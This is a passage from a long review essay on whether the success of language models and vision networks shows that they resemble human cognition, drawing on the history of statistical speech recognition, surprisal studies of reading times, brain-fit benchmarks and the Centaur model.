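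None of this has yet refuted innateness, however. Katzir's claim is only about what a learner can get from the amount of language a child hears, so a network trained on thousands of times as much is no counterexample. A counterexample would also have to lack the constraint that is supposed to be innate, which is hard to establish when nobody fully understands a network's biases. Kodner and colleagues ask what the biases that make a network learn well could be, if not some form of universal grammar. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the biases exist and might even be innate in people, but they think the models refute the narrower idea that such biases must be rigid and specific to language. That seems to be about as much as a how-possibly argument can show at present.

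Suzuki and Sugawara take from Cao and Yamins two requirements for a language model to count as a how-actually explanation. First, the model must receive the same sort of input as people, do the relevant task, and broadly predict how people behave, including where they slow down and make mistakes. Second, its internal states must map onto those of the brain by the kind of simple transformation that scientists use to map one person's brain onto another's. Vision networks arguably meet both requirements. Language models meet the first in part, since they do well on many grammar tests but underestimate how much trouble people have with certain confusing sentences. The second requirement is harder to test. Anatomists know the order of the main stages in visual processing, so they can check whether a network's layers follow it. Researchers have not agreed on a sequence of stages for language, and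 Tremblay and Dick's survey of the field found no consistent definition even of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two most famous language regions in the brain.

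## The record of working systems, from rule-based translation to current AI

Engineers have been building machines to handle language since the 1950s, and their record gives some idea of how often systems work well without resembling a human speaker. This evidence is observational, since nobody assigned theories to builders at random, and computers, data and budgets all grew while the theories changed. But the record shows which ideas the builders of working systems relied on and how some confident predictions turned out.

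### Rules written by hand

The early designs followed linguistic theory closely. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) describes the usual plan for a translation program. The program analyses the forms of the words, then the syntax of the sentence, and turns the result into a logical statement of the meaning. From that statement it builds a syntax tree in the other language and fills in words with the right endings. People had to write the dictionaries, both grammars and the rules linking them to meanings, and the program learned nothing from data.

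Rule-based systems were very expensive to build and, as Futrell and Mahowald recount, often could not cope with the exceptions in real language. Popescu-Belis adds that they did not help anyone understand how people translate. Generative linguistics is a theory of what speakers know and doesn't include a method for choosing between two possible translations, so it could be true and still not be enough to build a good translation system. But in the 1960s many people expected formal grammars to become the basis of language technology, and success would surely have counted in the theory's favour. By Bayes' rule, failure must then count against it, at least a little.

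### IBM's speech recogniser and translator

Frederick Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes how a group at IBM took the other route. (The initials stand for automatic speech recognition and machine translation.) As a student at MIT he had sat in on Chomsky's lectures and thought of switching to linguistics, but he became an information theorist, and in 1972 he took charge of IBM's new speech group. The group treated recognition as the recovery of a message from a noisy channel. Let A be the sound that reaches the machine and W a string of words. The recogniser looks for the W that maximises

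P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that someone would say those words. By Bayes' rule, the W with the highest product of the two terms is also the most probable given the sound.

IBM's management assumed that the group would need linguists and lent it three. The group first worked on recognising sentences from a small artificial grammar, for which P(W) was known exactly. Around 1978 it moved on to real sentences from IBM's office correspondence, which required a language model for English. One of the linguists, Stan Petrick, had said, "I will just make a little grammar," but he never did. The group instead predicted each word from the two before it, using counts from a collection of text. The resulting system, Tangora, had a vocabulary of 5,000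 words and ran at close to the speed of speech, but speakers had to train it on their own voices first and pause between words. The engineers supplied a pronouncing dictionary, an alphabet of about fifty speech sounds and the general form of both models, and they estimated the probabilities from data.

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. The program treats the French sentence as if its speaker had been thinking in English, and searches for the English sentence most likely to have come out as the French one. It learned its probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Nobody in the group spoke French when the project began. A reviewer for a 1988 conference rejected the first results with the comment, "The crude force of computers is not science." Chomsky made much the same complaint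 at MIT in 2011.

Jelinek is best known for a remark from a 1988 workshop: "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." People often quote it as a verdict on linguistics, and he later gave a lecture called *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists*, partly to dispel the impression that he disliked linguists. In Jelinek's own history, the three linguists on loan to his group simply went back to their old department. His group was "sure" that grammar would do better than word triples. In 1987 it commissioned a large collection of English sentences with their structure marked by hand, which it later used to train programs that parse sentences. Those programs learned their probabilities from data, but people supplied the idea that sentences have phrases and marked the phrases in each example.

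Grammar helped the recognisers less than the group had hoped. Adding parts of speech did not improve the language model. More elaborate models based on decision trees did, but not by enough to justify the complication, especially once the internet offered enormous amounts of text. However, Wang, Stolcke and Harper (2004), in *The Use of a Linguistically Motivated Language Model in Conversational Speech Recognition*, note that models with grammatical structure had given significant improvements over word-sequence models, though usually with much more computation, and they built one that needed less. Linguistic knowledge therefore did sometimes help. An engineer may also have good reason to drop a theory that helps, if more data gives the same improvement for less work.

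The word-triple model is the most useful case for the argument about P(S | not M), the chance that a system unlike people would work well. Chomsky had already ruled it out as a full account of English with his argument against word tables, and Jelinek called it crude, but it remained the standard for many years. So a system can succeed at a job like taking dictation with a badly false account of the speaker. But dictation is a narrow job, and inferring the same about a system that can hold a conversation would be a stretch. The noisy-channel half of the design is also more plausible as a description of people, for the reason Norvig gave about listening.

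### Neural language models

In 2011, the year of the MIT symposium, Ilya Sutskever and his colleagues published a neural network that wrote sentences like "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests". They called it a surprisingly good language model, which it was for its time. Developers of later models have built in even less linguistics than IBM did. They choose the network's design, the training text and a method for splitting words into pieces, and they train the network to predict the next piece. The network learns its vocabulary, grammar and facts from the text.

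A system trained only to predict text can also translate. As Hao (2025) explains in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, if a text reads "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs' is:", the most likely continuation is a correct Italian translation, so a good enough predictor has to be able to translate. In practice, systems trained only on prediction might respond to a question by rephrasing it. OpenAI fixed this around 2022 by further training its models on tens of thousands of instructions with human-written answers, and on human ratings of the models' own answers.

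Hao notes that recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, have a mathematical bias towards connections between nearby words. Transformers don't have this bias, which may be part of why they handle grammar so well. But the Google team that invented them in 2017 wanted a translation system that could process all the words of a sentence in parallel, because recurrent networks were hard to train. The team wasn't aiming for any resemblance the transformer may have to something in people.

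### Predictions of failure

Generative linguists made several predictions about what statistical systems could not do. The oldest dates from 1957, when Chomsky wrote that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote. Norvig reports that Fernando Pereira tested this with a model that sorts words into categories, trained on newspaper text, and found the first sentence 200,000 times as probable as the second. In case the newspapers had quoted Chomsky's example, Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books printed between 1800 and 1954, and found the first sentence still about 10,000 times as probable.

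The prediction as written is false, but Hao defends the underlying idea that nobody can infer anything about a new sentence from counts of past ones without some theory of how to generalise. Chomsky was describing a learner that only counts whole sentences, which nobody builds. Every working model includes some way of generalising, so on Hao's reading the two sides agree.

A more recent prediction comes from *Structures, Not Strings*, a 2015 article by Everaert, Huybregts, Chomsky and colleagues. It points out that English speakers can ask "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" but not "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Futrell and Mahowald cite this pair as something that statistical approaches were supposed to be unable to learn. The article makes that claim less directly. It uses the pair to argue that language is not designed for communication, since the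 second question would be useful. A page later, it says that statistical methods applied to unanalysed data "fail to distinguish these cases properly", where "these cases" refers to all the constraints in the article.

Current chatbots reject the second question, but this is weak evidence, because linguists have printed this pair, with the bad sentence labelled, in articles that the models may have been trained on. New sentences make a better test. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021) found that models and people scored alike on most questions of this general type, but not when the missing phrase was a subject, as *mechanics* is. Models have improved a great deal since then. The pattern is hard to learn from examples, because in a sample of speech that children heard, the bad pattern is absent and the good ones that resemble it are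 nearly absent too. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) discusses a close relative, "Who did you say that loves Sue?", which is bad although "Who did you say loves Sue?" is fine. It cites a count of 11,308 utterances spoken to children or in their hearing, in which no question took a subject out of a clause beginning with *that*, and only two took anything else out of such a clause.

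The article's examples from Google Translate are easier to check. In June 2015 the service, a descendant of IBM's design, turned the French for "the apple eats the boy" into "the boy eats the apple". IBM's formula explains the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the French words favour the literal translation by 50 to 1, but the English language model assigns 1,000 times as much probability to the boy eating the apple. The product then favours the wrong sentence by 20 to 1. The service also turned a Dutch question about whether the aunt's husband was kissing the woman into "Shore man of my aunt's wife?", because *kust* can mean "kisses" or "coast". Today's models translate both sentences correctly. Everaert and colleagues diagnosed the fault well, but it was a fault of that system, not of learning from text.

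The same article describes a success for generative theory that language models have not matched. In "Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to", the phrase "which politician" fills two gaps, one after *in* and one after *to*. Such sentences hardly ever occur. Linguists noticed them in the 1960s and later worked out from theory that they should exist and where they should be impossible. A language model might handle these sentences perfectly, but it would not have given anyone a reason to look for them.

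Berwick et al. (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, made a narrower claim about recurrent networks. Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen had trained small ones on speech addressed to children, with each word replaced by its part of speech. The networks seemed to have learned to favor "Is the boy who is hungry nearby?" over "Is the boy who hungry is nearby?" Berwick et al. trained similar networks and examined what they predicted after "Is the boy who". The activation was 0.184 for a verb and 0.055 for an adjective. When they gave the networks only the final pronoun, the figures were almost the same, 0.173 and 0.055, which suggests that the networks relied mostly on the last word.

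Simple counts of word pairs had also done well on these questions, and Berwick et al. confirmed that this was largely an accident of English. *Who is* occurs often in ordinary questions like "Who is that?", so the counts favor it in relative clauses too. When they labeled the relative *who* and *that* separately from their other uses, accuracy fell from 96% to 69% on one set of 100 sentence pairs, and from 87% to 20% on another.

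Berwick et al. doubted that simple recurrent networks could be much more powerful than word-pair models on one kind of question, and wrote that harder questions remained to be tried. Futrell and Mahowald describe them as doubting that recurrent networks in general could ever be much more powerful. Berwick et al. seem to have been right about the simple networks. By 2016 larger recurrent networks were beginning to make verbs agree with distant subjects, and current models form questions like those Berwick et al. discussed without difficulty. Critics usually erred by drawing a general conclusion about statistical learning from a correct diagnosis of the systems they had. Nick Chater and his colleagues, who were optimistic about statistical learning, also wrote in 2006 that neural network models of language "often scale poorly".

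### Computing power, data and money

IBM began its research on speech because it worried that computers would soon be so powerful that nobody would need better ones. According to Jelinek, someone suggested speech recognition as a problem that would use a lot of computing. A system that learns from data improves as computers get faster and text becomes plentiful, while a grammar written by hand mostly stays the same. Futrell and Mahowald credit much of the revival of neural networks to computing power. This history is therefore hard to interpret as a contest between theories, because a fair contest would hold computing power and data fixed, and both grew.

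Norvig offers money as one measure of success, though he admits that it may seem crass. He estimates that work descended from Shannon's theory brings in several trillion dollars a year, and work descended from Chomsky's theories well under a billion. But revenue also pays for the next round of machines and researchers, so it is a cause of success as well as a result. Piantadosi declared Chomsky's approach refuted in 2023, although OpenAI had demonstrated its text generation in 2019. Hao attributes the delay to the technology becoming a commercial success in the meantime. This is probably part of the reason, but the models had also become far better at language by then.

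Norvig's switch from rules to probabilities is harder to explain by money alone. The people around him were switching too, many after years of work on the old methods, and he saw nobody move from probabilities to rules. This is good evidence that probabilistic methods were better for building systems. It is weaker evidence about how speakers use language, since a true theory can be useless to an engineer. Particle physics, for example, describes what steel is made of better than a bridge builder's handbook does, but the handbook is more useful for building bridges.

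### What the technology has taught about the mind

Popescu-Belis asks whether someone who can build a chatbot understands how human language works, as someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time. He concludes that language technology has not substantially deepened our understanding of how minds process language. He finds little in a transformer that resembles a brain, beyond simple units that pass signals along weighted connections. Models also learn mainly by completing text, whereas children learn by constantly interacting with other people. He suggests that as the models get better at language, their creators seem to understand less about how the models do it.

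Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, interprets the same history as the success of a scientific programme. In 1990 the psychologist Jeffrey Elman proposed that a network could learn the structure of language by trying to predict the next word. Many people thought this hopeless, but it now works with a general-purpose network, a simple rule for reducing prediction error, a way of tracking connections between distant words, and a great deal of text. Lupyan dismisses criticism of models for drawing bad syntax trees, since his five-year-old can't draw one either.

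Lupyan also describes an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 tried to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. One result was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Raters found the model's sentences about as meaningless as the people's. Chomsky used his 1957 example to argue that grammar is separate from both meaning and probability, and a system built on probability can now produce similar sentences on request. However, Lupyan found that models trained only on prediction struggled to do this until they were trained further on a small set of instructions, none of them about grammar.

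These two views conflict less than they seem to. Popescu-Belis wants an explanation of how people actually process language, and chatbots have not provided one. Lupyan has evidence for an explanation of how people could process it, Elman's idea that prediction can teach structure, and that idea's success was surprising.

### Chess, mathematics and intelligence

The same inference has a longer history in research on intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They thought a machine had little chance of playing well unless it thought like a person. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Grandmasters had helped with its openings and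 its method of scoring positions, but no human player searches like that. Newell, Shaw and Simon had therefore put P(S | not M) much too low.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), drew a general lesson from research on chess, Go, speech and vision in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers had repeatedly built their own ideas of how people think into their systems. This helped for a while, but then general methods of search and learning, which keep improving with more computing power, overtook it. Enthusiasts for language models often cite the essay, but if it is right that systems succeed by using more computation, whether or not they think as we do, then their success is little evidence of how people think.

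Sutton is not sure that language models fit his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that they depend on a huge amount of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. On this view, text is another way for people to put knowledge into a system by hand, though its writers did so unknowingly.

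AI has since solved problems that no one had solved by hand. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, which the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That month it also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* covers that proof, and Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said its construction is completely new. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

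These proofs show that a trained network can do original mathematics of the highest order, but not how people do it. A mathematician can check every step of a proof without learning how anyone thought of it. Deep Blue played chess using search methods that its engineers gave it, whereas language models learned from an enormous amount of mathematics written by people and may well have picked up some human ways of thinking from it.

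The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), thinks even results like these fall short of human intelligence. He distinguishes closed domains, where the rules or the data are already settled, from the frontier of science, where researchers still have to agree on what counts as data. In the 1980s a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but its users had given it figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the pattern from the noise. Collins counts chess, Go, mathematical problems and protein folding as closed domains, and accepts that machines can make discoveries in them that people cannot. He locates human intelligence in groups rather than in brains. English, for example, belongs to the society that speaks it, and scientists invent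 new language together as they argue about what they have found.

The autumn's proofs do not refute this, since the rules for a valid proof were fixed in advance. They do challenge the claim in Collins's title, because a completely new construction is close to what mathematicians mean by new language. His distinction also needs a way to tell in advance which domains are closed. Before 1997 many people would have said chess was not closed, and if a field counts as closed whenever a machine succeeds in it, no result could count against him. A better test would be for him to name an unsettled scientific dispute, over what to measure or which results to trust, that he expects no AI system to help resolve.

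## Whether better systems match people and brains better

If engineering success is evidence that a system works the way people do, systems that do the job better should generally resemble people more. Researchers can check this by scoring good and bad systems on the task and on how well they predict something measured in people, such as how long readers look at each word. If the two scores rise together, success is a guide to resemblance. If the best systems match people badly, there must be ways of succeeding that are unlike the human one, which raises P(S | not M).

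In both language and vision, the two scores rose together for some years and then stopped doing so.

### Reading times

Readers spend longer on words they don't expect. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy later developed, the effort a word takes is proportional to its surprisal. To test a language model against readers, researchers need the model's surprisal for every word of a text and the time that people spent on each word. They get the times by tracking people's eyes, or from self-paced reading, in which people press a button to bring up the next word. They then fit a regression along these lines:

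time on word t = a + b₁ × surprisal(t) + b₂ × surprisal(t − 1) + c₁ × length(t) + c₂ × frequency(t) + error

The equation includes the previous word's surprisal because a difficult word often slows people down on the next word. It includes length and frequency because long or rare words take longer to read anyway and tend to have high surprisal. The researchers then fit the equation again without the surprisals and compare the two log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the fitted equation gives to the actual reading times. The more the surprisals raise the log-likelihood, the better the language model predicts reading times.

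Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, compared seven models in this way, using 289,726 gaze durations from ten people reading newspaper editorials. A gaze duration is the time the eyes spend on a word before first leaving it. Four of the models counted word sequences, one was a small recurrent network, and two combined the network with the best counting model.

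| Model | Perplexity | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, one previous word | 291 | 151 |
| Counts, two previous words | 191 | 218 |
| Counts, three previous words | 172 | 224 |
| Counts, four previous words | 169 | 228 |
| Recurrent network | 113 | 231 |
| Network and counts, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
| Network and counts, best weights | 73 | 284 |

A straight line relating perplexity to the gain accounts for 94% of the variation among the seven models. This clearly supports Norvig's view, because perplexity measures only how well a model approximates text, yet it was closely related to how well the model predicted readers. But there were only seven models, and the recurrent network was a partial exception. Its perplexity was a third lower than that of the best counting model, but it predicted readers hardly any better. The effects are also tiny. With surprisals from the best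 model, readers looked at a word ten times less probable for only about three milliseconds longer.

### Larger models, worse fit

The pattern broke when models got much larger. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 transformers from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used data from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and the newspaper reading data that Goodkind and Bicknell had used. In every family, the smallest model fit both datasets best, and each larger model fit them less well even though it predicted the text better. This trend was statistically significant in five of the six pairings of model family and dataset.

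These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Oh and Schuler also tested some of the previous generation's smaller models, which researchers had trained themselves, and found that these generally predicted readers less well than the large pretrained ones. So the fit seems to rise as models go from bad to fairly good, and then to fall as they improve further. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that the fit peaked after about two billion word-pieces of training for most models of contemporary size. That is less than 1% of GPT-3's training data, but more than a child would hear in a century.

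To find out why better predictions make a worse model of readers, Oh and Schuler looked at which words the larger models matched readers worst on, and found that these were names. After *Elvis*, a large model gives *Presley* a probability close to one and therefore very little surprisal, but people tend to slow down at names. Other nouns and adjectives showed the same problem. On the worst groups of words, the smallest and largest models typically differed by more than two bits of surprisal per word.

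In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation* (2024), Oh, Yue and Schuler traced this to rare words. They sorted the words of four reading collections into fifths by frequency, and the reversal was strongest in the rarest fifth. They then followed eight Pythia models of different sizes through training, using copies the developers had saved and released. Up to about two billion word-pieces, models of all sizes improved on rare words at much the same rate, and their fit to readers improved too. After that, the larger models kept getting better at rare words, and their fit got worse. The team also limited the models to the last 49, 24 or 9 word-pieces of text. This hurt the larger models more, so part of their advantage came from using earlier text.

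This explanation is convincing and helps account for the rise and fall. During training, a model's predictions start out uninformed and move towards the actual statistics of an enormous body of text. A reader's expectations lie somewhere in between, because a reader has seen far less text and forgets much of it. The model's predictions therefore come fairly close to the reader's expectations and then move past them. So better prediction is evidence that a model is becoming more like a reader only up to some point, and we can't tell from the perplexity score where that point is.

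### Predictions from inside the network

All these studies took their surprisals from the model's final output. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) argued that this was a mistake. A technique called the logit lens feeds the numbers at an intermediate layer of a transformer straight into the final step, showing which word the network would have predicted had it stopped there. This gives a separate surprisal for each word at each layer.

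Kuribayashi and colleagues did this with models of up to 66 billion parameters and 15 sets of human data. For self-paced reading of the ten stories, layers in the second fifth of the network improved the fit more than three times as much as layers in the last fifth (23.75 against 7.11, in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood). When they compared models by their best layers instead of their last ones, larger models generally fit the data as well as smaller ones or better. Slower human responses matched later layers. One example is the Maze task, in which people choose between two possible next words, which makes them use more of the context. On the same stories, the improvement for this task was 1.63 in the first fifth of the network and 31.81 in the last.

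This shows that something in large models does resemble a reader, but the title claims too much. The early layers' surprisals were close to those of a model that predicts from the previous word alone, so a large network may match readers at that depth because it hasn't yet used most of what it has learned. There were also exceptions, with larger models still doing worse on the Maze data for the ten stories and in several of the 13 languages the team tested with multilingual models.

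Riccio and Maturo (2026) point out in *The Depth of a Prediction* that Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. This is a concern because a model with 64 layers has more chances to get a good score by luck than one with 12. However, luck can't be the whole explanation, because in many of the billion-parameter models around 80% of the inner layers beat the best final-layer score in their family.

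Riccio and Maturo chose layers on one part of the data and tested on another. They also asked something new, which was whether it matters *when* a network settles on its prediction. For a network with L layers, let s₀ be a word's surprisal before the first layer and sᵢ its surprisal after layer i. They define the word's resolution depth as

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, where vᵢ = (i − ½)/L

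D is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, weighted by the size of the change. In a four-layer network, one word's surprisal might go 12, 6, 4, 4, 4, which gives D = 0.19, while another's goes 12, 12, 10, 8, 4, which gives D = 0.69. Both words end up at a surprisal of 4, but the second gets there much later in the network.

Across 81,957 words from eight English collections, people read words more slowly when the model's prediction settled in later layers than when it settled in earlier ones, even when the words were equally surprising. Adding this measure improved predictions of new data by only 0.00026 log-likelihood units per word, about a third of the gain from adding the model's overall uncertainty about the next word. Most of the improvement came from two collections, and when Riccio and Maturo treated the eight collections as a sample of possible ones, the average gain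 was not distinguishable from zero. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the benefit in seven of the eight collections, so depth does seem to carry some information about readers, but it would be premature to conclude that people and transformers go through similar stages.

Surprisal from the layers tried so far cannot fully explain some reading difficulties. In a garden-path sentence like "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take *raced* as the main verb and have to start again when they reach *fell*. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) notes that surprisal underpredicts how hard such sentences are. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), Kuribayashi and others found in 2026 that deeper layers do better on syntactically difficult passages, while shallower ones do better on ordinary reading.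 So there is no single human-like layer, and anyone who uses inner layers needs a theory of which one to use when.

### Object recognition and the visual system

Vision researchers compare networks with brains in a similar way. They show monkeys a set of images while electrodes record from the visual system, then give the same images to a network and record the activity of its units. For each recording site, they fit

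predicted response = Wz + b

where z is the list of activities in one layer of the network, and W and b are numbers estimated from most of the images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to the remaining images. A neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore divide the score by the highest value that the noise allows.

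This line of research began in 2014, when Daniel Yamins and his colleagues reported that units in networks engineers had trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. A network trained only to recognise objects predicted the neurons' responses better than one trained directly to predict them. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe this work as having transformed vision science. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that grew out of it, now lets anyone submit a model for testing against dozens of neural and behavioural experiments.

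For several years, models that recognised objects better also predicted neurons better. According to Linsley and colleagues, that trend then reversed. On Brain-Score, neural fit rose until models got about 70% of the images right on ImageNet, the standard recognition test, and explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, more accurate models predicted the neurons less well. The team found a similar reversal in a second set of monkey recordings, using hundreds of networks from a public library. About 30% of those networks were as accurate as people. One of the few that beat people, released in 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small 2019 network designed for phones.

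Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks use different features. In an online game, people marked the parts of each picture that mattered for recognising the object, and the team compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy and then fell sharply, as networks began to use features such as background textures and even watermarks. But when the team trained networks to attend to the parts people had marked, neural fit improved. So the networks are capable of a closer match, but ordinary recognition training no longer leads to one.

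Does the fit really get worse, or does it only stop improving? Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, have better-controlled evidence on this, because they trained over 600 networks themselves instead of taking whatever engineers had released. They compared the networks with monkey recordings from four stages of the visual system, and with the mistakes that primates made in recognising objects. If C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, their fitted curves are

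neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural fit = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

When C rises from a million to a billion, the predicted neural score rises only from 0.42 to 0.46, while the predicted behavioural score rises from 0.39 to 0.60. The neural curve levels off at 0.48. The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score, but extremely slowly. Reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, so the far end of that curve deserves little weight. Gokce and Schrimpf found that neural fit plateaus rather than declines. The plateau seems to be the safer conclusion, since the publicly released networks differ in many ways besides accuracy.

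Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found the same plateau in eight datasets from monkeys and people, recorded with four methods. They also found that networks of very different designs reached similar scores once they had enough training. This partly supports the contravariance principle that Futrell and Mahowald rely on, but the networks could be growing more like one another without growing more like the brain. Further training on brain recordings raised the scores moderately, and in most cases the gains carried over to other datasets.

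The largest gains came from giving the regression more brain recordings to estimate W and b from, with no change to the network. The score rose by about the same amount each time the number of recordings doubled. A score of 0.48 therefore partly reflects how much data the researchers had for connecting the network to the brain. This undermines interpreting the score as the percentage of the visual system that a model has right.

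### Correlation and causes

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues objected to this way of scoring models in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). In ordinary photographs, many features occur together, such as an elephant's outline and its skin. If a network recognises elephants by their skin and a monkey recognises them by their outline, the network's activity can still predict the activity of the monkey's neurons, because every elephant in the test pictures has both. To find out which feature each one uses, an experimenter has to separate them, for example with a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin. Bowers and his colleagues argued that high-scoring networks do badly at explaining the results of such psychology experiments.

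In one reply, Tal Golan and others argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so when one network fails an experiment, researchers learn something and can build another. Defenders of benchmarks also pointed out that controlled experiments can be added to a benchmark, and Brain-Score includes behavioural tests. Both replies are reasonable, but the people making them largely accept the objection, because they rely on controlled experiments to decide between models. A high average score on ordinary photographs would then be a reason to test a network in those experiments.

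### Brain responses to language

Brain studies of language mostly use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow while people read or listen. As in vision, researchers predict the brain's response from the activity in a layer of a network. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that language models that predicted words better also predicted these responses better. This seemed to conflict with the reading-time results, where large models that predicted words better predicted reading times worse.

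Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data More Poorly*, think the size of the regression explains the conflict. A larger model has more units per layer, which gives the regression more predictors. Their first experiment compared 25 models, with between 768 and 9,216 predictors, and larger models predicted better on three of the five datasets. But larger models also predicted better when they repeated the comparison with untrained copies of the Pythia models, whose parameters were still random. An untrained network has learned no English, but it mixes the incoming words in thousands of different ways, and some of the mixtures happen to correlate with human responses.

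Lin and colleagues measured what training adds by subtracting each untrained model's score from the score of its trained version. They did this for five datasets at four depths in the network. In 14 of the 20 comparisons, training added significantly less as the models grew. On three of the datasets, including both sets of brain recordings, its contribution dropped to zero at a few billion parameters.

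In one of the two brain datasets, each person's regression had up to 5,120 predictors and at most about 308 sentences to learn from, which is a reason for caution. The pattern was the same, though, with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so copes better with having too many predictors. On that dataset, a sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted the responses about as well as several of the smallest untrained models did. Some of the apparent resemblance between brains and language models was therefore probably due to sentence length and position.

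Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues dealt with the same problem differently in *From language to cognition* (2025). They compared eight model sizes at 34 points in training, selecting the same number of units from each model so that larger ones had no advantage in the regression. As Lin and colleagues report, fit to the brain then neither rose nor fell with size. It rose early in training and later levelled off or declined. It also followed the models' growing command of grammar more closely than their command of facts and reasoning, which kept improving afterwards. That would make sense if the brain areas in question deal mainly with language rather than other kinds of thinking.

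### Centaur

Engineers built the systems discussed so far for particular tasks, and researchers compared them with people afterwards. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues instead trained a model on human behaviour. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices, and wrote each experiment out in ordinary English. They then added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained the added parameters to predict which option each person chose. They named the result Centaur.

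Centaur's average surprisal per choice was 0.44 (using natural logarithms) for people who were not in its training data, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, where the others gave about 56% or 57%. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. It also outperformed plain Llama when the team changed the story around a task, added a third option to a two-option gambling task, or used a kind of logic problem that was not in the training data.

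No other model has predicted human choices across as many tasks as Centaur. This breadth matters because a chance resemblance is much less likely to hold up over many experiments than in one. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) cites Centaur as an example of such breadth.

Critics ran their own tests on Centaur. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and several colleagues gave it memory tests in which it could recall as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It could also give reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions for some tasks, or replaced them with an order to always give the same answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. A person would have followed the new instructions,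 so Centaur seems to rely partly on patterns in the record of earlier choices without using the task description.

These are serious failures for a model of the mind, though they don't invalidate the results on new participants. Binz and colleagues had also proposed a use for Centaur that the criticism doesn't affect. They took a simple theory of how people choose between products with several ratings, and looked for choices that Centaur could predict and the theory could not. They used those choices to find what the theory was missing, and revised it until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The resulting theory was short enough for a person to read. Centaur doesn't need to work like a mind for this use, as long as it shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable.

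### How much a good fit is worth

If one system gives each word the same probability as another does, the two fit reading times equally well, even if only one of them builds syntactic trees. *Syntactic Belief Update* describes this as surprisal's indifference to representation, which some researchers like and others complain about. It's convenient for testing whether prediction matters in reading, but it doesn't help researchers find out how readers represent a sentence.

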